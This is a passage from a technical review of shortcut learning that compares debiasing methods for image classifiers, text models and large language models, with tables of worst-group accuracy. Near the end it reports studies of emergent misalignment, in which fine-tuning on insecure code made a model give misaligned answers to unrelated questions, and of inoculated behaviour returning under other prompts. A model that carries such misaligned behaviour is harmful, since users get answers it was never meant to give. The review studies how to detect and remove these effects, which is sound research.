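Wang and colleagues sort recent results by how the methods use group labels. The table shows some of their worst-group accuracies, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

| Use of group labels | Method | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | 59.1% |
| None | XRM with group DRO | 83.1% |
| Validation, to choose a model | Environment inference (EIIL) | 76.3% |
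| Validation, to choose a model | Just Train Twice | 79.0% |
| Validation, to choose a model and fit the final layer | Last-layer retraining | 83.8% |
| Validation, to choose a model and fit the final layer | ProME | 87.0% |
| Training and validation | Balanced sampling | 81.3% |
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 83.4% |

XRM scores within a point of group DRO without any group labels, although it also benefits from the balanced validation images in Waterbirds. When the validation set has group labels, labelling the entire training set as well seems to bring no further improvement. However, these figures come from separate papers, so differences of one or two points mean little. ProME's lead comes mostly from CivilComments. How a network learns its features may also matter less than such tables suggest, since refitting the final layer nearly eliminated the differences between versions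 of ProME.

#### Correcting only a few directions

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, propose a method for designers who do not know which groups matter. It is called MARLA and works as follows:

1. Train a network in the standard way on 80% of the training data.
2. Give each remaining example the weight exp(γ(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the true class.
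3. Find the *k* directions in the network's features along which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the network's scores that depends only on those directions, and add it to the original scores.

With γ = 4, an example with *p* = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with *p* = 0.9. If *k* is 10 and there are two classes, the correction has 20 parameters, while a new final layer for a ResNet-50 has about 4,000. Without group labels, MARLA reached 90.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 75.3% on CheXpert. Accuracy fell to 82.0% and 56.4% when Gourabathina and colleagues let the correction use all directions.

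MARLA was the best method on five of the seven datasets tested and within a point of the best on the other two. Like Just Train Twice, it assumes that the network's mistakes indicate which groups it neglects, so wrong labels can mislead it. It also cannot help if the network's features do not contain the core feature.

Applying these methods where they are not needed can lower worst-group accuracy. On GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease, standard training reached 93.3% worst-group accuracy. Without group labels, Just Train Twice lowered this to 67.2%, while MARLA reached 94.2%, about the same as standard training.

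Gourabathina and colleagues also tested methods with partial knowledge, where the designers know one attribute, such as age, but the evaluation covers combinations of age and sex. On GRACE with only age known, Learning from Failure scored 39.7%, compared with 91.1% for standard training and 92.6% for MARLA. Knowing some groups doesn't guarantee good performance on the others. They prove that, for at least one group, if group DRO leaves it out, then either standard training is already an optimal solution for the remaining groups or some optimal solution does worse than standard training on the omitted group.

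### Is worst-group accuracy the right target?

An invented example with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are sick, shows why higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower precision in SubpopBench.

| | Cautious model | Sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients detected | 45 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged by mistake | 18 of 900 | 198 of 900 |
| Accuracy on the worse class | 45% | 78% |
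| Average accuracy | 92.7% | 78.0% |
| Precision for "sick" | 71% | 28% |

Changing the alarm threshold could turn one model into the other without changing what the network has learned. The results on CheXpert show the same pattern. Gourabathina and colleagues list last-layer retraining at 75.8% worst-group and 79.1% average accuracy, compared with 41.7% and 88.6% for standard training. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed patient causes compared with a false alarm.

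#### Calibration within groups

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that shortcut learning is a calibration problem. When a calibrated model gives patients a 70% probability of being sick, about 70% of them are sick. Standard training tends to calibrate a model within each group, so its predictions match the group's prevalence, the share of its patients who are sick.

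Their example is again the collapsed lung and the chest drain. In their training data, three quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and three quarters of the others did not. If the two classes are equally common, 75% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without. Where the drain no longer predicts the disease, a model that reflects these rates overestimates the probability of a collapsed lung for patients with drains and underestimates it for the rest.

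The remedy is to adjust the scores as if every group had the same prevalence π*. For a score *r* in a group with prevalence π, the adjusted score is

*r*′ = (π*/π) *r* / [ (π*/π) *r* + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) (1 − *r*) ].

With π* = 50%, two patients can change places:

| Patient | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Without a drain | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The patient without a drain looked less likely to be ill only because few such patients in the training data were.

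Kina and Petersen fit the adjustment for each group on validation data and leave the network unchanged. They evaluate it separately on images where the drain points to the right answer and images where it points to the wrong one. The adjustment raised a standard network's AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on the misleading images. On the others, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 because the network could no longer benefit from the drain. Last-layer retraining did worse on the misleading images, with an AUC of 0.45.

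This is good evidence that the network had learned signs of the disease itself. The adjustment mainly changes how patients with drains compare with patients without them, and it adds no information from the image. But the test set has only 100 images, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Kina and Petersen choose settings using the harmonic mean of the two AUCs. For AUCs of 0.995 and 0.23, the harmonic mean is 0.37, the ordinary average is 0.61, and the minimum is 0.23. Like the minimum, the harmonic mean penalizes a model that improves one group at the expense of the other, but it also depends on the better group, so it uses all the validation data. That should make it less sensitive to a few images than worst-group accuracy.

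Adjusting the scores requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, whereas group DRO and last-layer retraining need group labels only during development. A radiologist can label chest drains, but not a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Kina and Petersen also propose a training version that penalizes differences between the groups' average scores, separately among sick and healthy patients. This version needs no group labels for new patients, and its harmonic mean with one pretrained medical network was 0.83, compared with 0.80 for adjusting the scores after training.

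## How the methods do on language tasks and in large language models

Most of the comparisons so far use images, where the shortcut is usually in a separate part of the picture. A researcher can replace the lake behind a duck without changing the duck. In text, the same words often carry both the shortcut and the meaning. Deleting "not" from a sentence removes a possible shortcut but also reverses the meaning.

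### How shortcuts in text differ

Word overlap, which HANS tests for, is the best-studied shortcut in tasks with two sentences. In an example from *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), "The judge and the president advised the scientist" does not entail "The scientist advised the judge", although the first sentence contains every word of the second.

Other text shortcuts include the negation words in MultiNLI and the identity terms in CivilComments. One text can contain several such cues, and they can suggest different labels. For example, "The judge did not advise the scientist" shares most of its words with "The judge advised the scientist", which suggests entailment, but it also contains "not", which correctly suggests contradiction. The negation word is real evidence, but weaker than the training data make it seem, so a good model should give it less weight instead of ignoring it.

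### A comparison on three tasks

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared nine earlier methods with their own, InterpoLL. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, FEVER (whether evidence supports a claim) and QQP (whether two questions ask the same thing), then tested it on data where the usual shortcuts lead to wrong answers. For MultiNLI, the test data was HANS, so the doubts about MultiNLI as a benchmark for negation matter less here. The table shows standard training, five of the earlier methods and InterpoLL.

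| Method | MultiNLI | FEVER | QQP | Average | Average on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.4% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 50.7% | 87.8% |
| Product of experts | 69.7% | 61.9% | 51.3% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.8% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 62.2% | 86.8% |
| Weak learner | 71.8% | 62.1% | 53.2% | 62.4% | 85.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 72.3% | 62.7% | 53.5% | 62.8% | 87.0% |
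| Group DRO | 72.5% | 64.1% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 87.1% |
| InterpoLL | 75.6% | 68.7% | 56.9% | 67.1% | 87.4% |

All of the methods beat standard training by more than ten points, and the earlier ones scored within about two points of each other. Group labels added little benefit. The weak-learner method, which uses a small network as its bias model, came within a point of group DRO.

The large gains on QQP are less impressive than they look. The task has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Standard training scored well below that because overlap misled the model, and most of the other methods only raised accuracy to slightly above chance.

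### How InterpoLL works

InterpoLL weakens the shortcut in the examples that contain it, whereas most reweighting methods give more influence to the examples that do not. It works as follows:

1. Train a very small language model on the task in the standard way. Treat the examples it gets wrong as the minority and the rest as the majority.
2. During the main model's training, pair each majority example with a random minority example that has the same label.
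3. Draw a number λ between 0 and 0.5 and mix the two examples' feature vectors in the main model: *z* = (1 − λ) · majority + λ · minority.
4. Train the whole main model to predict the shared label from *z*. Minority examples go through unmixed.

Suppose one feature measures word overlap and another measures whether the second sentence follows from the first. A typical entailment pair might have the values (1, 1), and an entailment pair with few words in common might have (0, 1). With λ = 0.4, their mixture is (0.6, 1). Mixing weakens the overlap signal and makes it vary from one mixture to the next, but leaves the entailment signal unchanged.

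InterpoLL doesn't require group labels at any step, but it treats the examples the small model gets wrong as the minority. It therefore still assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature. If the intended feature were easier, the small model would mostly get examples wrong when that feature was weak or absent, and mixing would weaken the intended feature's signal instead of the shortcut's.

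The assumption seems to hold on these datasets. The auxiliary models that Korakakis and colleagues tried found 93% to 97% of the known minority examples, although these figures do not show how many majority examples the models also selected. Accuracy on HANS stayed between 74.8% and 75.6% across the auxiliary models, but it dropped sharply when λ was drawn from other distributions. Because the λ comparison also used HANS, tuning on the test set may account for part of InterpoLL's lead.

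One of the robustness tests is hard to believe. With 5% of the training labels wrong, standard training fell from 84.9% to 41.8% on ordinary MultiNLI data and from 85.2% to 44.3% on CivilComments, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. So little noise should not lower scores this much, which suggests a problem with the setup. InterpoLL's much higher scores in that test (64.8% and 62.8%) are therefore weak evidence that it tolerates noise.

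The gains carried over to larger models. On T5 with three billion parameters, InterpoLL raised accuracy from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on the test set for QQP. But T5 is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

### What debiased models still encode

A model can stop using a shortcut in its answers but still encode information about it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured that information with a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from a trained model's internal representation alone whether all the words of the second sentence occur in the first.

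They scored the probe by compression. Half of the probe's examples have full overlap, so sending the answers without a probe would take one bit per example. A compression of 4 means the probe reduces this to a quarter of a bit. The next table gives some results for BERT on MultiNLI. The last column is accuracy on the HANS pairs where relying on overlap gives the wrong answer.

| Training | Compression | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
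|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Standard training | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, hand-built bias model | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Loss weighted by a small bias model | 4.9 | 74.0% |

The debiased models relied less on overlap, but overlap was easier to extract from their representations. Strengthening the correction within one method, by raising the exponent in the loss weight from 1 to 4, also made the shortcut easier to extract.

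Better robustness went with higher compression in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, but not for negation on MultiNLI. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models. Two of the methods also went against this pattern on SNLI, a related dataset, where they improved accuracy on HANS while making overlap harder to extract.

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found the same increase for every debiasing method it tested except its own. Korakakis and colleagues also found it, with compression for overlap rising from 2.9 under standard training to 4.5 under confidence regularization. Last-layer retraining scored 3.0, as expected for a method that leaves the features unchanged. InterpoLL scored 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is not clearly lower than standard training.

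A more extractable shortcut is not necessarily a defect. A model may have to detect overlap to discount it, and Mendelson and Belinkov suggest that information about negation could help it generalize. However, later training could cause the model to rely on this information again. Their results also mean that good scores on HANS do not prove that a model's learned features are free of the shortcut.

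### When debiasing moves the problem

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six tasks to find out what models use after a known shortcut is corrected. Each task had a shortcut that the debiasing method targeted and a hidden one that it did not. In one task, the model had to decide whether two sentences contained synonyms, such as "sickness" and "illness", or antonyms. The targeted shortcut was a trigger word ("love" or "like"), and the hidden one was whether both sentences began with the same phrase.

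The table shows how often BERT's answers agreed with each shortcut before and after training with a product of experts. A model that ignores a shortcut agrees with it about 50% of the time. The last column gives accuracy on test data without either shortcut.

| Task | Targeted shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 99% → 50% | 53% → 60% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
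| Compare two sums | 98% → 50% | 61% → 63% | 83.0% → 80.8% |
| Synonym or antonym | 90% → 50% | 75% → 100% | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| Find what a pronoun refers to | 92% → 48% | 73% → 100% | 50.2% → 50.6% |

Debiasing passed the usual test every time, because the targeted shortcut stopped influencing the answers. But on the two harder tasks, the model switched almost completely to the hidden shortcut. The Whac-a-Mole effect seen in UrbanCars therefore also occurs in text and with methods that use a bias model. Confidence regularization caused less switching. On the pronoun task it even reduced agreement with the hidden shortcut, to 65%, but it did not help the model learn the task.

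Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden shortcut to test whether the model would learn the task without it. The product of experts raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.2% on the comparison of two numbers, but only from 50.3% to 52.8% on the pronouns. Debiasing can redirect a model towards something it is able to learn, but it does not add ability. That limit depends on the model, and a larger model may easily learn a task that BERT cannot.

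### Shortcuts in prompts

Large language models can pick up a shortcut without any change to their weights. During in-context learning, the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model continues the pattern. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides the shortcuts that appear in this setting into two kinds. Some come from the model's earlier training, such as a preference for common label words or for the first or last option in a list. Others come from the examples in the prompt. If every example that mentions a city happens to be labelled negative, the model may label the next text about a city negative too.

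Increasing model size did not solve the problem in the reviewed studies, and in several of them larger models were more prone to shortcuts. A likely reason is that larger models are better at learning new rules from the examples in a prompt, including accidental ones. Size also did not help in one fine-tuning test from *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025). After training on instruction data with a 90% spurious ratio, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 31.4% and one with three billion scored 33.8%.

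*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that adding solved examples to the prompt was not enough to prevent shortcuts, and suggests asking the model to reason step by step. The models in the 2024 studies are now far behind the best ones, so their error rates are out of date.

#### Training a model to ignore a hint

A user's remark such as "I believe the answer is B" can change a model's answer even though the remark contains no evidence. Newer work tries to remove this kind of shortcut with consistency training, which teaches the model to answer the same way with and without the remark. This training does not need the correct answers, but someone has to know which cue to target and be able to remove it from the prompt.

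*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of this training on the same data. The versions match different things between the two prompts, from the final answers to the network's internal activity. All four made the models follow the trained cue less when it was wrong, but also reduced the influence of correct cues by about as much. On questions that a model got wrong on its own, it followed both right and wrong cues more than half the time before training and far less often afterwards. The two drops differed by at most seven percentage points.

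The training objective rewards this, since a model that ignores every hint satisfies it perfectly. Making the training answers depend on whether the hint was correct mostly weakened the correction. A sometimes useful shortcut therefore poses the same problem as the negation words, because the training suppresses a cue without teaching the model when to rely on it.

The correction also depended on the position of the hint, which always came before the question during training. Gupta and colleagues compared hints that had been about equally strong before training, and found that one of the methods removed 82% of the harmful influence on Llama when the hint came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them. The models still used the attention heads that carried the hint to the answer. Resetting these heads corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, compared with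 at most 12% for random heads in the same layers.

These experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from 2024. They show that such models still follow misleading hints, but they did not test the leading models of late 2026.

### Telling the model about the shortcut in words

A language model can also be given a description of the shortcut during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ask the model for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards.

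In their test of spurious correlations, Llama 3 8B rated restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning the ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. In the test data, this correlation was reversed. For inoculation, they added to each training prompt a sentence stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher ratings. Training with the best such sentence recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation.

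The instruction works much like the bias model in a product of experts. A model that already follows the instruction can fit the ratings with little change to its default behaviour, and it largely stops using the shortcut once the instruction is removed.

The sentence has to describe the shortcut accurately. Sentences about food or shoe size worked much worse, and specific wording worked better than vague wording. Testing candidate sentences on the untrained model helps in choosing among them, because those that made it rely more on ambiance were also better at preventing it from learning the shortcut, with a correlation of 0.90. The method requires knowing the shortcut but no group labels for the training examples.

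Inoculation does not erase the behaviour. When Wichers and colleagues used an inoculation sentence at test time, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without inoculation. Studies of other unwanted behaviour suggest that the exact sentence is not needed to bring the behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained without inoculation gave misaligned answers in 11% of cases when there was no system prompt. Inoculated models did so in only 2% of cases without a system prompt, but in 13% with some other prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) found that similar wording only partly explains which prompts bring a behaviour back, and that prompts are more likely to do so if they produce internal activity similar to that of the training context. Neither study concerns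 ordinary shortcuts in classification, but a designer who uses inoculation against one should test the model with more than the plain prompt.

#### Describing the right rule as well

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, use two descriptions, one of the intended rule and one of the misleading rule. Their training loss is

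*L*<sub>0</sub> + λ(*L*<sub>+</sub> − γ*L*<sub>−</sub>),

where *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss without a description, *L*<sub>+</sub> the loss with the right rule in the prompt and *L*<sub>−</sub> the loss with the misleading one. The minus sign means that training pushes the model away from the correct answer when the prompt recommends the wrong rule. λ and γ set the strength of the two additions.

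A small arithmetic task shows the effect of the descriptions. Every training example has the form (*y* − 2, *y* + 2) → *y*, so adding 2 to the first number and subtracting 2 from the second both give the right answer. For the input (17, 5), the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule on 65.3% of the test inputs and the second on 34.7%. After fine-tuning with the descriptions, it followed the intended rule on 96.3% of the inputs when that rule used the first number and on 100% when it used the second. The descriptions specified which number mattered but not the arithmetic, and the test prompts did not include them.

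The shortcut here predicts the label perfectly in the training data, so reweighting would fail. The descriptions supply the missing knowledge directly, and one pair of sentences is enough for the whole dataset.

The improvement was smaller on a more realistic task, diagnosing patients from written case histories. Some histories included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time in training. On test cases with a misleading suggestion, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 45.2%, far below the 68.2% without any suggestion. Just putting both rules into the training instructions lowered accuracy to 20.7%, so the result depends heavily on how training uses a description. For toxic comments about gender groups, the same model's average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.761 to 0.864.

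### Letting a language model look for the shortcut

These descriptions still have to come from someone who has noticed the problem. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give that job to a language model:

1. The language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each as a short program that returns true or false. One program might check whether the second sentence contains "never".
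2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model rewrites examples so that a pattern disappears but the meaning stays. If the classifier then becomes less confident in the associated label, it was using the pattern.
4. The remaining programs label the groups for last-layer retraining.

The third step matters because a correlation in the data does not always affect the classifier. On MultiNLI, BERT used nine of ten candidate patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model, used only six. On sentiment tasks, the method found no pattern that the classifier used, and retraining against the unused patterns did not help.

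Retraining with the verified patterns raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. On CivilComments it reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy, the same as last-layer retraining with human labels for the identities. The method relies on a language model to judge which patterns are irrelevant to the task and which edits preserve the meaning, so no person has to supply knowledge of the shortcut. It does not assume that the network learns the shortcut first, but it can find only patterns that a short program can detect. The classifiers it corrected were BERT and RoBERTa, so for now the results are evidence only that large language models can help to fix smaller ones.

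### Looking for the shortcut in the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and some researchers look for the shortcut in that change. Any weight change Δ*W* is a sum of simple parts,

Δ*W* = Σ<sub>i</sub> σ<sub>i</sub> *u<sub>i</sub>* *v<sub>i</sub>*<sup>T</sup>,

where each part reads one direction in the layer's input (*v<sub>i</sub>*) and writes one direction in its output (*u<sub>i</sub>*), and σ<sub>i</sub> gives its size. Two papers from 2026 use this formula with opposite assumptions about where the shortcut is.

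Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, assume that the shortcut is the largest part of the change that fine-tuning makes at each layer. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once to find that part, then restarts from the original model and removes from every gradient the component that would recreate it. This preserves whatever the original model had already learned along that direction.

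They prove that this finds the right direction if the shortcut is the same in every example and produces a stronger signal than the task, and the task's signal is spread over many directions. For example, if the average task gradient is a tenth as strong as the shortcut's and spread evenly over 25 directions, then with enough data the product of the two alignments (*u* and *v*) is at least 1 − 2 × 0.1/√25 = 0.96, where 1 is perfect alignment.

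The main test of GRASP concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The malicious character behind the training examples counts as the shortcut. The comparison includes two versions of concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which removes a chosen concept from the model's internal activity during training. Unlike GRASP, CAFT needs labels that identify the concept. The figures are for a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to write insecure code.

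| Method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Performance on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, first version | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, second version | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

In a second test, fine-tuning on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts raised the probability of right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.34 to 0.47. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.40. These traits appear in most or all of the training examples, which is consistent with the theory. If the task itself produced the strongest signal, GRASP would block some learning of the task, so the researchers advise users to inspect the direction before removing it.

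Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, instead assume that the task is in the largest parts and the shortcut in the smallest. They keep the largest 5% to 20% of the parts and delete the rest, without further training. On CivilComments, MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP, with three models of up to seven billion parameters, this reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

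Sun and Troitskii call the method label-free, but they chose the share to keep by measuring the gap on validation data with balanced groups, so a user would need group labels to make the same choice. Some of the gain may also come from undoing the fine-tuning, since deleting parts moves the model back towards its original state. They acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from selective removal of the shortcut.

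Both assumptions may be right for their own data. A malicious character shared by every example gives fine-tuning one strong and consistent signal, whereas negation words occur in only 7% of the MultiNLI examples. An experiment by Sun and Troitskii fits this explanation. They added to film reviews a marker that perfectly predicted the label, and the model learned little else during fine-tuning. Deleting the small parts no longer separated the shortcut from the task. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 87% only as the model returned to its state before fine-tuning.
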